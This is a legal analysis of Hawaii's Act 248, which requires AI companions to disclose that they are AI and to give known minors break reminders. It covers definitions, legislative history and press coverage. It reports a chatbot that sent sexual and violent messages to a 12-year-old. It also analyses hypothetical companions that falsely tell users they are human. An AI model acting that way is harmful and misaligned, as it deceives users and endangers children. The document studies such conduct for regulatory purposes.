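# Hawaii's Act 248: the duties to tell users they are talking with AI and to remind minors to take breaks

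## What Act 248 is and what it says about notices and breaks

Act 248 is a Hawaii statute on AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a user's friend, partner or confidant. Its formal title is the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act, and it passed the legislature as Senate Bill 3001. Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 July 2026, and it took effect the same day. It imposes duties on operators, meaning those who develop an AI companion and make it available to the public.

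Two of these duties concern messages to the user. An operator must give notice that its companion is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise believe they were talking with a human. It must also tell users it knows are under 18 that they are interacting with AI, even if nobody could mistake the product for a person. An operator may carry out this duty toward minors in either of two ways, only one of which requires reminding them at least once an hour to take a break. The Act does not require break reminders for adults.

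### AI companions and the legislature's concerns

AI companions differ from ordinary AI assistants mostly in their purpose. In a podcast episode, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, said that general tools write cover letters or find restaurants on a road trip, while companion chatbots exist for social interaction. The host and her sister were using Character.AI, one of the most popular companion services, to talk with an imitation of the fictional character Jacob Black. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Local educator shares tips to understand children's use of AI* (2026) included a photograph of a 17-year-old demonstrating the same service, where users can chat with characters such as EVE, from the animated film *WALL-E*. *Counterfeit Companionship*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, described more intimate uses, in which conversations and roleplay imitate close friendships and romantic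 relationships, mostly in text, though some systems have realistic voices. The Act has its own legal definition, which is based on three design features.

A parent's complaint led to the Hawaii proposal. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Legislators consider adding protections for children interacting with AI chatbots* (2026) reported that a constituent showed Senator Jarrett Keohokalole chat records between the constituent's 12-year-old daughter and a Character.AI chatbot. The chatbot had sent sexually suggestive and violent messages, although the girl had told it she was a child. Senators saw transcripts of conversations between a pre-teen girl and a chatbot at a hearing on 14 January 2026, and the bill followed nine days later.

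The signed Act, Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opens with findings that are mostly about minors. Lawmakers were worried about systems that "simulate human emotions, companionship, or emotional dependency" in ways that could confuse or harm a child. They objected to features designed to increase the time people spend on a product, such as gamification, emotional reinforcement and simulated attachment. They also saw a risk that minors would believe they were dealing with "a human being or a sentient entity". Their remaining concerns were minors' reliance on chatbots for mental health or crisis support that the systems cannot properly give, and minors' exposure to sexual content, grooming and encouragement of self-harm.

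The legislature based these concerns on "recent national and international reporting, academic research, and public safety investigations" but cited no specific sources. The findings therefore show what lawmakers wanted to prevent, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

The two notice duties match the findings fairly well. An AI notice addresses the fear that a child will mistake software for a person, and a break reminder addresses the fear about how much time children spend with it. But neither has to address sentience, so a companion could display a compliant notice that it is AI and still tell a 13-year-old that it has feelings.

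The findings name only one case, which is about social media. In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and for endangering children, and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The jury applied New Mexico's consumer protection laws, and Hawaii's lawmakers also chose consumer protection law to regulate AI companions. Act 248 adds one section to chapter 481B of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, and any breach of that section counts as an unfair or deceptive practice.

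In another finding, the legislature said it wanted to "proactively avoid the mandatory collection of data" such as identity documents for checking age. That is probably why the duties toward minors depend on what an operator already knows about a user's age, and why the Act does not require operators to find it out.

### Passage and structure

According to the legislative history in Civil Beat's *SB 3001* (2026), lawmakers introduced the bill on 23 January, and negotiators from the two chambers settled the final wording, known as the conference draft, on 29 April. Both chambers passed that draft on 6 May, the Senate by 25 to 0 and the House with no votes against. The bill went to the governor on 8 May.

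The Act took effect on approval, so operators had no grace period after the signature, although they could read the final text during the roughly ten weeks between passage and signing. Only the annual reporting duty starts later, in 2028. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, a comparison by three lawyers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), counts twelve states with such statutes at the start of September. Only those of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027.

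The new section has nine subsections. Subsections (a) and (b) contain the notice duties. Subsection (c) lists further duties that protect all users, (d) adds protections for minors, and (e) covers the annual reports. The other four cover the consequences of a breach, the position of companies that only supply the underlying AI model, the Act's relation to other laws, and definitions.

### The two notice duties side by side

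In the table, a "known minor" is a user who the operator actually knows, or is reasonably certain, is under 18. Under subsection (b), operators can satisfy the duty toward these users with either a disclaimer that stays in view (the permanent-label option) or a notice at the start of each session plus an hourly reminder (the timed-notice option).

| | General AI notice, subsection (a) | Known minors, subsection (b): permanent-label option | Known minors, subsection (b): timed-notice option |
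|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | People of any age who interact with the companion | A known minor | A known minor |
| **Trigger** | "A reasonable person" would come to believe that they are interacting with a human | The operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor | The operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor |
| **Content** | The companion "is artificial intelligence and not human" | The user "is interacting with artificial intelligence" | At the start, that the user "is interacting with artificial intelligence"; each hour, a reminder "to take a break from the chat", together with a statement that AI generates the conversation and that the user is not talking with a person |
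| **Timing** | The subsection sets no time and no frequency | Throughout, as a "persistent visible disclaimer" | "At the beginning of each session" and "at least once per hour" in a continuous interaction |
| **Manner** | "Clear and conspicuous" | "Clearly and conspicuously" | "Clearly and conspicuously" |
| **Break reminder** | No | No | Yes |

Only one of the three columns includes the break reminder. A 40-year-old who talks with a companion for six hours without stopping has no right to one. When the operator knows that a user is 15, that user will get a reminder if the operator has chosen timed notices, but need not get one if the operator keeps a permanent label on the screen instead. If the operator neither knows the 15-year-old's age nor is reasonably certain of it, subsection (b) does not apply, and the teenager is in the same position as the 40-year-old.

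The general AI notice is required only if a reasonable person would think the companion is human, so an operator whose product plainly comes across as software doesn't have to notify adults. Known minors must be told they are talking with AI whatever impression the companion makes. A known 16-year-old must get the notice even if the companion is a cartoon robot that sounds like a robot. Both duties apply when a known minor uses a companion realistic enough to pass for a human.

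### The Act's other duties

Operators must adopt a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts or an intent to self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer them to a crisis service, and must use "evidence-based methods" to measure the risk. They may not program a companion to present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, and they must take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging serious violence against others. For known minors, the Act bars points or similar rewards given at unpredictable intervals and intended to increase use, as well as output that discourages the user from leaving. It also requires operators to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit and sexually objectifying content for these users, and to provide screen-time tools for minors and their parents. From 1 January 2028, operators must report each year to the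 state's Behavioral Health Administration on their crisis referrals and protocols.

An operator that chooses the permanent label, and so sends no break reminders, must still provide the screen-time tools and may not let its companion coax a known minor into staying in a conversation.

### How officials and reporters described the law

Most public accounts of Act 248 were broader or vaguer than its text. The day after the signing, Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026) said that operators must "disclose when users are interacting with AI and encourage breaks during long conversations". Readers would assume that both duties cover every user. The story mentioned minors only in a quotation from Senator Keohokalole about the purpose of the measures, and it did not mention the permanent label, which allows an operator to avoid break reminders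 altogether. The sentence accurately describes what a known minor would see under the timed-notice option, but it overstates what the Act requires for everyone else.

The wording on breaks does not seem to have come from the governor's press release. Hawaii Office of the Governor's *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* (2026) refers only to "certain disclosures" in its summary of the Act and does not mention breaks. The bill's official description, which Civil Beat reproduces, uses the same phrase. Maui Now's *Gov. Green signs legislation to support kūpuna care and strengthen AI protection* (2026) and Big Island Video News' *New Artificial Intelligence Laws Enacted in Hawaiʻi* (2026) reprinted the governor's summary, and The Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting ‘deepfakes’* (2026) condensed it. The phrase is not wrong, but a parent could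 not learn from it who gets which notice, or when.

Elsewhere, the governor's release was less precise, crediting the Act with guidelines to prevent "misrepresentations that a chatbot is of human likeness". The Act's only direct rule on a companion claiming to be human applies when a user is seeking or receiving crisis help for self-harm or suicide, and it requires the operator to take reasonable measures to prevent such claims. The Act does not ban them generally. In the same release, Representative Trish La Chica described the new laws as "requiring AI companions to identify themselves as non-human", which leaves out the reasonable-person condition for adults.

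Two accounts from May had already left out that condition. The legislature's announcement of final passage, Hawai'i House Democrats' *Hawaiʻi State Legislature Passes SB3001 CD1*, described a duty to "clearly disclose when users are interacting with artificial intelligence rather than a human". Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi State Legislature passes Artificial Intelligence Disclosure And Safety Act* repeated the sentence almost word for word. Neither mentioned breaks. Both also used the term "conversational artificial intelligence" for the platforms, although the negotiators had just changed it to "AI companion" throughout the bill.

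Even the negotiators' own explanation of their changes, Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026), does not mention the permanent-label option. It describes disclosures "at least once per hour" where an operator knows or is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. That is the correct audience, which most of the press accounts got wrong, but someone who read the report without the bill would conclude that hourly messages were compulsory.

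Tobey and colleagues wrote that all twelve state laws require providers to disclose clearly and conspicuously that users are communicating with AI, though they added that the scope of the requirement varies. Hawaii requires this disclosure for known minors, but for adults only when a reasonable person would take the companion for a human.

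## Which products, companies and users are covered

The notice duties in Act 248 apply only when the product, the company and the person each meet a definition. The product must be an AI companion, and the company must be its operator. For the duty toward minors, the person must also be a known minor with an account. Lawmakers rewrote several of these definitions before passing the bill, and in some cases the meaning of a single word leaves it unclear who must comply.

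### The definition of an AI companion

The Hawaii State Legislature defined an AI companion as a system that uses AI or emotion-recognition software and is designed to simulate "a sustained human or human-like relationship" with its user. The definition lists three ways a system does this. It keeps information about past sessions and the user's preferences, which makes the conversation more personal and keeps it going. It asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond replying to what the user wrote. And it sustains a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

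Whether a program counts as an AI companion depends on what it was designed to do. A program that nobody built for companionship does not become an AI companion just because a lonely person grows attached to it. A product built to behave like a close friend is an AI companion even if the company sells it as a wellness coach. The Act does not explain how an enforcer would prove design. Internal documents would be the best evidence, but a court could probably infer a good deal from how the product behaves.

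The feature about emotional questions will cause the most argument. If a user writes that her dog has died and the chatbot says it is sorry and asks whether she wants to talk about it, the question is arguably still part of a direct response. A message the next morning asking how she is coping would be unprompted. The Act does not state how many such questions a product must ask, or how often, before it counts as having the feature.

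### Whether a product needs all three features

The word "and" comes before the last feature on the list, so in ordinary English a product needs all three. Under section 1-18 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, however, "or" and "and" each have "the meaning of the other or of both". The rule dates from 1869.

Hawaii courts have not applied it mechanically. The case notes printed under the section include one decision that gave "and" its normal joining sense and another, on a penal statute, that read "or" as offering alternatives, as it normally does. Of three other decisions in the notes, one read "or" as "and", one replaced "or" with "and" in a statute on public accountancy, and one found the word "and" not necessarily decisive. The notes to section 1-14 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, on the usual meaning of words, favor keeping the ordinary meaning. A court needs "substantial justification"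 to disregard a word's accepted meaning, although it must also consider the evils that the provision is supposed to cure.

Two bills to end the rule failed. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Construction of Laws* (2008) would have repealed section 1-18. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Construction of Laws* (2013) would have given both words their dictionary meanings, while still letting "or" mean both where the context required it.

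So a state lawyer could argue that one or two of the features are enough. The argument would be most attractive against a product that remembers everything and discusses a teenager's private life every night, but discusses feelings only when the teenager brings them up. The legislature's findings about simulated attachment describe such a product well.

But the company would probably have the better case. According to its report, the Hawaii State Legislature's conference committee replaced a definition that covered chatbots in general with the one for AI companions. Reading "and" as "or" would undo part of that narrowing, because much software remembers preferences, but the enforcer would still have to show that the product was designed to simulate a relationship. A company that drops emotional check-ins purely to escape the Act is therefore taking a moderate legal risk.

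### How the exemptions disappeared

Act 248 has no list of exempt products. Tobey and colleagues found that all eleven other state laws exempt chatbots with business purposes or narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game. Hawaii's bill also had exceptions until late March.

The Hawaii State Legislature's original bill regulated any "conversational artificial intelligence service", meaning publicly accessible software that primarily simulates human conversation. It exempted six kinds of product:

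- products for developers or researchers
- features within other software that is not itself a conversational AI service
- tools limited to a narrow topic
- products for business customers
- voice assistants on consumer devices
- tools that a business uses only internally

The exemption for features within other software was hard to reconcile with the definition, which expressly included systems integrated into social media platforms. In testimony for a hearing on 10 February, Google asked senators to remove the words about integrated systems. The Hawaii State Legislature published that testimony together with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Google gave the examples of Google Maps, which uses generative AI to help people discover places, and its assistant Gemini, which can summarize a document inside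 Google Docs. The legislature's next draft removed the words and kept the exemption.

The House technology committee then added a seventh exemption, for customer service. The exemption appears in the resulting draft, but the committee's report, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1269-26* (2026), mentions only an amended definition.

Critics of the exemption focused on chatbots built into larger platforms. Mick Tobin, co-founder of the Young People's Alliance, a youth-led advocacy group, wrote to the House consumer protection committee for its hearing on 24 March, where the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026) also submitted testimony. Tobin argued that the exemption would cover Snapchat's My AI and Meta AI on Instagram because each is a feature inside a social media app. The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle non-profit, raised the same objection and also named Gemini.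 The objection was sound for My AI but overstated for Gemini, which people can also use as a standalone product.

The committee went further than this criticism required and removed every exemption, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1484-26* (2026). Within days, Google, the broadband provider Charter and two trade associations, CTIA for wireless companies and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked for the exemptions back. Their requests are in the testimony for the House judiciary committee's hearing on 1 April, which opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). CTIA warned that the bill now applied to nearly all chatbots, including those that answer questions about a phone bill. CCIA said that AI tutors, language apps and research tools were covered too.

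CTIA and CCIA had reason to worry, because the definition still covered anything that primarily simulated human conversation. The judiciary committee did not restore the exemptions, and its report, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026), does not discuss the request. The conference negotiators instead limited the bill to systems that simulate a relationship. This excluded most of the tools the two groups were worried about, even without the exemptions, but still covered a companion inside a social network.

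The table follows the definitions through the main drafts. "Account holders" here means people with an account or a profile.

| Draft | Product | Exemptions | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, 23 January | Conversational AI service, including systems integrated into other platforms | Six | "Develops or makes available" | Account holders and guests |
| First Senate draft | Conversational AI service | Six | "Develops or makes available" | Account holders |
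| First House draft | Conversational AI service | Seven | "Develops or makes available" | Account holders |
| Second and third House drafts | Conversational AI service | None | "Develops or makes available" | Account holders |
| Conference draft, now Act 248 | AI companion | None | "Develops and makes available" | Account holders |

### Five products under the test

A dedicated companion app is clearly an AI companion if it remembers the user, checks in on their mood without being asked and talks about their life. Roleplay apps can be harder to classify. One whose characters forget everything when a chat ends lacks the memory feature. If only some of the characters remember, the Act does not specify whether to test the app as a whole or each character, though the word "system" suggests the whole app.

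General assistants are much harder to classify. An assistant with memory retains preferences, and it will discuss a user's divorce for months if the user keeps returning to it. But it usually doesn't ask unprompted emotional questions and, more importantly, isn't designed to simulate a relationship. Google told legislators that, for users under 18, it had developed Gemini to help prevent claims of sentience and the simulation of human-like relationships. If those safeguards work, they are good evidence that the version for teenagers is not a companion, but weaker evidence about the version for adults. An assistant with an optional "friend" personality, or one that sends messages asking how the user is feeling, comes much closer to the definition, and its operator could not safely assume that the Act excludes it.

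A chatbot's location inside a social network no longer matters. Tobin wrote that Snapchat pins My AI to the top of teenagers' chat lists, that they cannot remove it, and that it remembers conversations across sessions. If so, My AI has the memory feature, and teenagers who confide in it may supply the personal dialogue. Tobin also wrote that children treat it like a friend, but this is only indirect evidence of how Snapchat designed it. Whether the act covers My AI is uncertain and probably depends on whether it asks about feelings unprompted, which Tobin did not address.

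The Act almost certainly does not cover ordinary customer-service bots, even without an exemption. A phone company's bot may refer to last month's fault and ask whether the customer is satisfied, but that does not amount to a relationship, and the bot does not carry on a dialogue about the customer's personal life.

A talking toy can fit the definition, such as a plush bear that remembers a girl's name and her friends, asks whether she felt sad at school, and talks with her every evening. The earlier drafts regulated a "software application, web interface, or computer program", but the Act refers to a "system", so it should not matter that the toy is a physical object. The Act also drops the earlier exemption for voice assistants. It is less clear whether the girl counts as a covered user, because she may not have an account.

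### Which companies count as operators

An operator is "a person who develops and makes available an AI companion to the public", and "person" in a statute normally includes companies. The definition has no minimum revenue or number of users, so a two-person startup has the same duties as Meta.

A company that builds a companion and offers it to the public under its own name is clearly an operator. The definition is harder to apply when one company builds the companion and another offers it. Through the last House draft, the definition read "develops or makes available", but the conference committee changed "or" to "and". The conference report lists sixteen specific amendments that don't include this change, so it can only fall under the seventeenth item, a catch-all for "technical, nonsubstantive amendments".

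Yet the change could matter a good deal when one company develops a product and another offers it. Suppose a studio builds a companion and licenses it to a telephone company, which offers it to customers under its own brand. Under the earlier wording, both were operators, the studio because it developed the companion and the telephone company because it made it available. If "and" means that one company must do both, the studio can argue that it offers nothing to the public and the telephone company that it developed nothing, so neither would have to notify anyone.

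There are decent arguments against such a gap. Section 1-18 allows a court to read "and" as "or" here too. The negotiators described the amendment as nonsubstantive, which also helps the state because such an amendment should leave the definition's meaning unchanged. The Act also still provides that an app store or search engine that "merely provides access" to a companion is not by itself an operator. An app store does not develop the companions in it, so it would hardly need this exclusion if every operator had to be a developer.

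A licensee would reply that legislators change a word in a definition only for a reason, and that the app-store sentence is left over from earlier drafts. The state's arguments look somewhat stronger, but the question is unsettled. The gap may also be narrower in practice, because a licensee that writes the companion's personality or decides what it remembers has arguably developed it.

Despite the app-store exclusion, a company that runs an app store is still an operator of any companion it builds itself.

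### Model developers and Aidgentic's objection

Many chatbots run on a model that another company trained. Under subsection (g), a model's developer is not liable under the section when a third party's system, built to provide a companion, breaks the rules. If a startup builds a companion on one of OpenAI's models and fails to give a notice, the startup is responsible, not OpenAI. But a model developer that offers its own companion to the public must comply like any other operator.

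Aidgentic, a small agency that helps businesses adopt AI, objected to this. In February it was the only opponent among the witnesses the Senate committees listed in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026). Its chief operating officer, Coltrane Kubo, argued that safeguards against content about suicide or sex are part of the underlying model, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control, so a small business that builds on such a model cannot guarantee that it will never produce harmful output. Kubo compared holding that business liable to holding someone who builds websites liable for a flaw in the web browser, and warned that local firms might close or move to another state.

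The objection has some force for the Act's duties on content, but several of those duties require only "reasonable measures" or "reasonable efforts". An operator can also filter output, choose a different model or restrict what its product discusses, so Kubo's claim that the problem lies wholly outside its control is overstated.

The objection is weak for the notice duties, because the operator builds the application, including the on-screen label and the hourly reminder, and neither depends on what the model generates. Firms like Aidgentic also have less at stake since the definition changed. Tools that automate a small company's paperwork or answer its customers are not AI companions, so a firm that builds only those tools has no duties under the Act.

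### Users and guests

A user is someone who "has or generates an account or profile to use an AI companion". The original bill also counted people who used a service as guests or through temporary accounts. Google told the Senate committees that this was unworkable because a company could meet the bill's requirements only for people who had logged in. The committees removed guests from the definition, and their report described the change as "clarifying".

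Google's argument is persuasive for some of the duties. An operator can hardly give a parent control over the settings of an account that doesn't exist, and it usually knows less about a guest's age. But neither a permanent label nor a timer that starts when a conversation opens requires an account. The committees could have kept only the notice duties for guests.

A 14-year-old who uses a companion without logging in is therefore not entitled to the notices for minors, even if she tells it her age. But the general AI notice in subsection (a) depends on what "a reasonable person interacting with an AI companion" would believe, and that person doesn't have to be a user. A guest who would otherwise take the companion for a human should therefore get the notice.

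The definition of an AI companion requires a simulated relationship "with a user", so the maker of a product with no accounts or profiles could argue that the product has no users and is therefore not an AI companion. That argument may be hard to win, because a product that remembers people between sessions has to store information about them. The Act does not define "profile", and a court might well decide that a stored record of someone's name, preferences and past conversations is one.

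Shared accounts are a more common problem. If a mother registers the talking bear in her own name, she is the user, and a literal reading excludes her daughter. If the setup asks for the child's name and birthday, it is much easier to argue that the daughter "has" a profile, and the company knows her age.

### When an operator knows that a user is a minor

A minor is anyone under 18. CCIA wanted the bill to protect only children under 13, the cutoff in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. It argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old playing games. The legislature kept the age at 18. CCIA was worried about restricting teenagers' access to information. A notice does not restrict access, so the argument has little bearing on subsection (b).

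The duty applies only if the operator has "actual knowledge" or "reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, and the Act defines neither term. On any sensible reading, an operator has actual knowledge if a user enters a date of birth that makes them 15. Reasonable certainty must cover somewhat more than this, or the term would be redundant. It might apply where a user gave no birth date but a parent wrote to the company about the account, or where the company's own records place the user in a group aged 13 to 17. A guess based on slang or an interest in homework would not be enough.

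The Act does not settle whether a company knows that a user is a minor when the user says so only to the chatbot. Such statements are probably one of the most common ways for a chatbot to receive evidence of a user's age. In the complaint that led to the bill, a 12-year-old girl had told the chatbot that she was a child. Even if no employee read that chat, a prosecutor would point out that the company's own system received the statement and could respond to it. The company would answer that users say all sorts of things in roleplay, and that it cannot be reasonably certain that any of them are true.

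The Young People's Alliance and the Transparency Coalition criticized the standard in almost identical words in their testimony for the hearing on 1 April. They argued that an operator could avoid its duties by never asking users their age and ignoring signs that they were children, because it could then plausibly claim that it was never reasonably certain a user was a minor. They proposed that the duties should also apply where an operator "should reasonably know in the course of business" that a user is a minor.

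The Transparency Coalition proposed instead to define "knows". An operator would know any age that a user stated in a chat the operator had a right to access, and any age that the operator assigned to a user for advertising or product development. This definition would have settled the 12-year-old's case in her favor, and it expressly would not have required operators to collect new data. The Young People's Alliance suggested borrowing a stronger rule from a rival measure, House Bill 1782, which called for "reasonable and proportionate age assurance measures" where a product posed a material risk of harm to minors. The group also noted that companies already have technology for estimating age.

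Lawmakers adopted none of these proposals and kept the standard from the January bill. Negotiators added the Act's only explanation, a finding against compulsory identity checks, at the end of the process. The finding gives a serious reason to reject mandatory age checks, because they would require adults as well as children to prove their age, and a company that discusses people's most private worries would also hold their identity papers.

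That argument is weaker against the more modest proposals, because neither "should reasonably know" nor the Transparency Coalition's definition would have required anyone to show an identity document. The best defense of the legislature's choice is that liability for what a company should have known would encourage cautious companies to check everyone's age anyway. That could well happen under "should reasonably know", but it is much less likely under the Transparency Coalition's definition, which concerned only information the company already had.

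The rule gives operators a bad incentive to gather as little age data as possible. A company that asks for users' ages takes on duties toward every minor who answers honestly, while a competitor that doesn't ask may have no such duties. The competitor could still take them on if age data it gathers for another purpose, such as advertising, makes it reasonably certain that a user is a minor.

Most states with such laws chose a threshold closer to what the critics wanted. According to Tobey and colleagues, the protections for minors usually apply if the provider knows or has reason to know that a user is under 18. Unlike Hawaii, Colorado and Georgia also require companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate age, although Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that a user could reach features that can produce sexually explicit content.

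## The duty to tell users they are talking with AI

Subsection (a) of Act 248 requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice that a companion is AI and not human whenever a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The Hawaii State Legislature set no interval, placement or wording for this notice. Apart from the name of the regulated product, the subsection is the same as in the bill the legislature received in January.

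### When the duty arises

Once a product counts as an AI companion, the question is what a reasonable person using it would believe.

The test is objective, so the state does not have to show that the companion fooled anyone, and one unusually credulous user does not trigger the duty. An operator can break the law even if it sincerely thought its product came across as software. Subsection (a) does not mention intent, and the state's Office of Consumer Protection testified to the House judiciary committee that section 480-2 requires no proof of it.

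Hawaii's courts already use a similar test in consumer cases. In *Courbat v. Dahana Ranch, Inc.* (2006), a couple booked and paid for a horseback tour online and learned only on arrival that they had to sign a liability waiver. The Supreme Court of Hawai'i adopted a test from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under which a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers "acting reasonably under the circumstances" and is material, meaning that it concerns something important to their choice.

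The court did not decide whether the ranch had deceived the couple. It held that applying a reasonable-person standard is ordinarily up to the judge or jury at trial, unless the evidence supports only one conclusion. The operator of a borderline companion therefore can't count on an early ruling that its product obviously seems artificial. The state would also have less to prove than the couple did, because any breach of Act 248 is automatically an unfair or deceptive practice, whether or not the missing notice was material.

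The Act does not specify whether the reasonable person shares the age or vulnerabilities of the companion's typical users. The Hawaii State Legislature's conference committee wrote that "certain vulnerable groups" are at higher risk of being deceived by AI that mimics human empathy, and the Office of Consumer Protection had named seniors and children. The phrase "under the circumstances" in the *Courbat* test would help the state argue that a companion marketed to elderly widowers should be judged by how a reasonable elderly widower would perceive it. But subsection (a) refers only to "a reasonable person", so a court would probably start with an ordinary adult.

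### Three companions under the test

Suppose an app has "AI" in its name, lets users choose their companion's personality during setup, and shows the words "your AI friend" above the chat. No reasonable person would take this companion for a human, however affectionate its messages are, so the operator owes adults no notice under subsection (a).

Suppose a voice companion called Daniel hesitates, laughs and talks about his weekend. Whether a reasonable person would think he is human depends largely on how they came to be talking with him. A woman who picked Daniel's voice and temperament from a menu knows that he is a product. A man who calls a number from an advertisement promising "someone to talk to" has no such clue, and a reasonable person in his position would probably think Daniel was human. If Daniel has a profile with a photograph on a social network, among the profiles of real people,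 a jury could decide either way. The operator should give the notice, which is easy to give.

The third companion answers "yes" when a user sincerely asks whether it is human. This is the easiest case for the state if nothing on the screen identifies the companion as AI. The user's question suggests that the product already seemed human enough to cause doubt, and the answer leads the user to the wrong conclusion. The case is harder if there is a prominent AI label above the chat, because most people would probably trust the company's label over a character's line, especially in a roleplay where they had asked for a human character. They might not if the companion had spent months insisting that the label was a legal formality.

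Outside a crisis, Act 248 does not prohibit a companion from falsely claiming to be human. The operator can comply with subsection (a) by correcting the user's impression, without changing the companion's answers. The operator may still be violating older law, because subsection (h) preserves duties under other statutes. A false claim to be human fits the *Courbat* test well, since most people who confide in a friend would consider it important whether that friend is a real person.

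### Whether a label prevents the duty or fulfills it

The Act does not settle how the first app's labels affect the duty. The duty may never arise, because with the labels nobody would be misled. Or a court might first consider how the companion would come across without the labels, and then treat them as the required notice.

The difference matters when a label is weak, such as a small gray "AI" badge beside a character's name. If the badge counts as part of what a reasonable person sees, the operator only has to show that such a person would have noticed and understood it. If the badge counts as the notice, it must be clear and conspicuous and indicate that the companion is "not human", and it might well fail to meet those requirements.

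The wording favors treating labels as part of the product, because a person "interacting with an AI companion" sees its labels too. Judging the product without its labels fits the Act's purpose better, since an operator could not then avoid the standard for notices by using a label that fails to meet it. But that reading requires a court to imagine a version of the product that does not exist. The two readings will usually lead to the same result, because a label that reliably stops people from being misled is very likely to be clear and conspicuous. Even if labels count as part of the product, a company could not safely remove them once users had seen them, because the labels keep the duty from arising.

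### What "clear and conspicuous" means

The Act does not define the phrase. Hawaii's courts follow the plain meaning of unambiguous words, and in ordinary English a notice is clear if people can understand it and conspicuous if they will readily notice it. That meaning does not settle where the notice should go or how large or loud it must be.

The closest Hawaii authority is a set of advertising rules, the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Unfair or Deceptive Practices In Advertising* (1981). Under these rules, a seller who advertises something as "free" with another purchase must state the conditions "clearly and conspicuously". This means saying them aloud at the start of a spoken offer, or placing them next to a written offer, where a footnote marked with an asterisk is not enough.

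These rules apply to retail advertising and do not bind notices under Act 248, but they are a useful analogy because they come from the state's own consumer protection office and deal with the same phrase. They suggest that a companion that writes needs a written notice in or beside the chat, and one that speaks needs a spoken notice. A sentence in the terms of service looks a lot like the footnote.

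Section 480-2 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Unfair competition, practices, declared unlawful*, requires courts and the Office of Consumer Protection to give "due consideration" to the FTC's rules and decisions and to federal court rulings on the equivalent federal law. They must take this material seriously but don't have to follow it. Strictly, the requirement applies to interpreting section 480-2, and Act 248 is part of chapter 481B. A court would probably consult FTC material anyway, because a breach of the Act is by definition a breach of section 480-2.

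The *Courbat* test also came from the FTC, but it binds Hawaii's lower courts because the state's highest court adopted it. An appeals court restated the test in a dispute about whether a vehicle was in good working order, according to the Hawaii State Judiciary. The test defines deception but does not set how prominent a notice must be.

Courts will often need a trial to decide whether a particular notice was good enough. The case notes to section 480-2 include a 2014 decision about a restaurant that a franchisee ran under another company's brand. The court would not fully dismiss the deception claim against the brand's owner before trial because the parties still disputed whether any notices told the public who ran the restaurant. Like subsection (a), the case concerned whether customers knew who they were dealing with.

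### Whether one notice at sign-up is enough

Suppose a man creates an account in January and sees a full-screen notice that his companion is AI. In April, the companion tells him it is a real woman in Hilo. The operator has shown him no other notice since he signed up.

The operator can reasonably argue that it has complied. Subsection (a) requires "a" notification and sets no schedule, while subsection (b) requires either a "persistent" disclaimer or notices at each session and each hour. The legislature evidently knew how to require repetition and did not require it for adults. It also did not specify that the notice must come first. By contrast, House Bill 639, a 2025 proposal before the Hawaii State Legislature, would have barred businesses from using a misleading chatbot "without first disclosing" what it was.

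An earlier version of Act 248 also helps the operator. The second House draft from the Hawaii State Legislature required operators to take reasonable measures to prevent statements that would lead a known minor to think a chatbot was human or sentient, unless a clear and conspicuous disclosure "simultaneously accompanied" them. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance had proposed this wording, taken from House Bill 1782, in testimony to the Hawaii State Legislature (2026). The conference committee deleted the provision, so the operator could argue that lawmakers had considered requiring a notice at the moment of a false claim and had decided against it, even for children.

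The state would reply that the deleted clause mainly limited what a chatbot could say, so its removal is weak evidence of when subsection (a) requires a notice. It would also point out that the duty depends on what someone "interacting" with the companion would believe. Elena's claim might well convince a reasonable person by April, and a screen from January is hardly conspicuous to someone reading her message then. *Courbat* gives this some support, because the court did not treat disclosure at some point as automatically enough. The couple knew about the waiver before they got on the horses, but the court still wanted a trial on whether the failure to mention it at booking was deceptive.

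The state has the better argument when a companion claims to be human, because otherwise an operator could disclose at sign-up that the companion is AI and then let it deny this indefinitely. If the companion never contradicts the notice, one notice is probably enough, because a reasonable person doesn't forget within weeks that they signed up to talk with software.

### The stricter rule for known minors

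For known minors, subsection (b) makes the user's beliefs irrelevant, so the operator cannot defend itself by showing that a teenager already knew the companion was AI.

A sign-up notice alone cannot satisfy this duty, because a permanent label must stay in view and the timed-notice option restarts with each session.

The Act does not define a session. A girl who opens the app after school clearly starts one, but it is less clear whether she starts another when she switches to a different app for ten minutes and comes back, or answers her companion's message from the lock screen. An operator that defined a session as lasting until logout could show one notice and then none for months, because many people never log out of phone apps. A court would be unlikely to accept that definition, since the notice would be little different from one at sign-up. Treating each return to the conversation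 after a real break as a new session is safer. The notice should appear before or with the companion's first message, because one that arrives twenty messages later is not at the beginning of the session.

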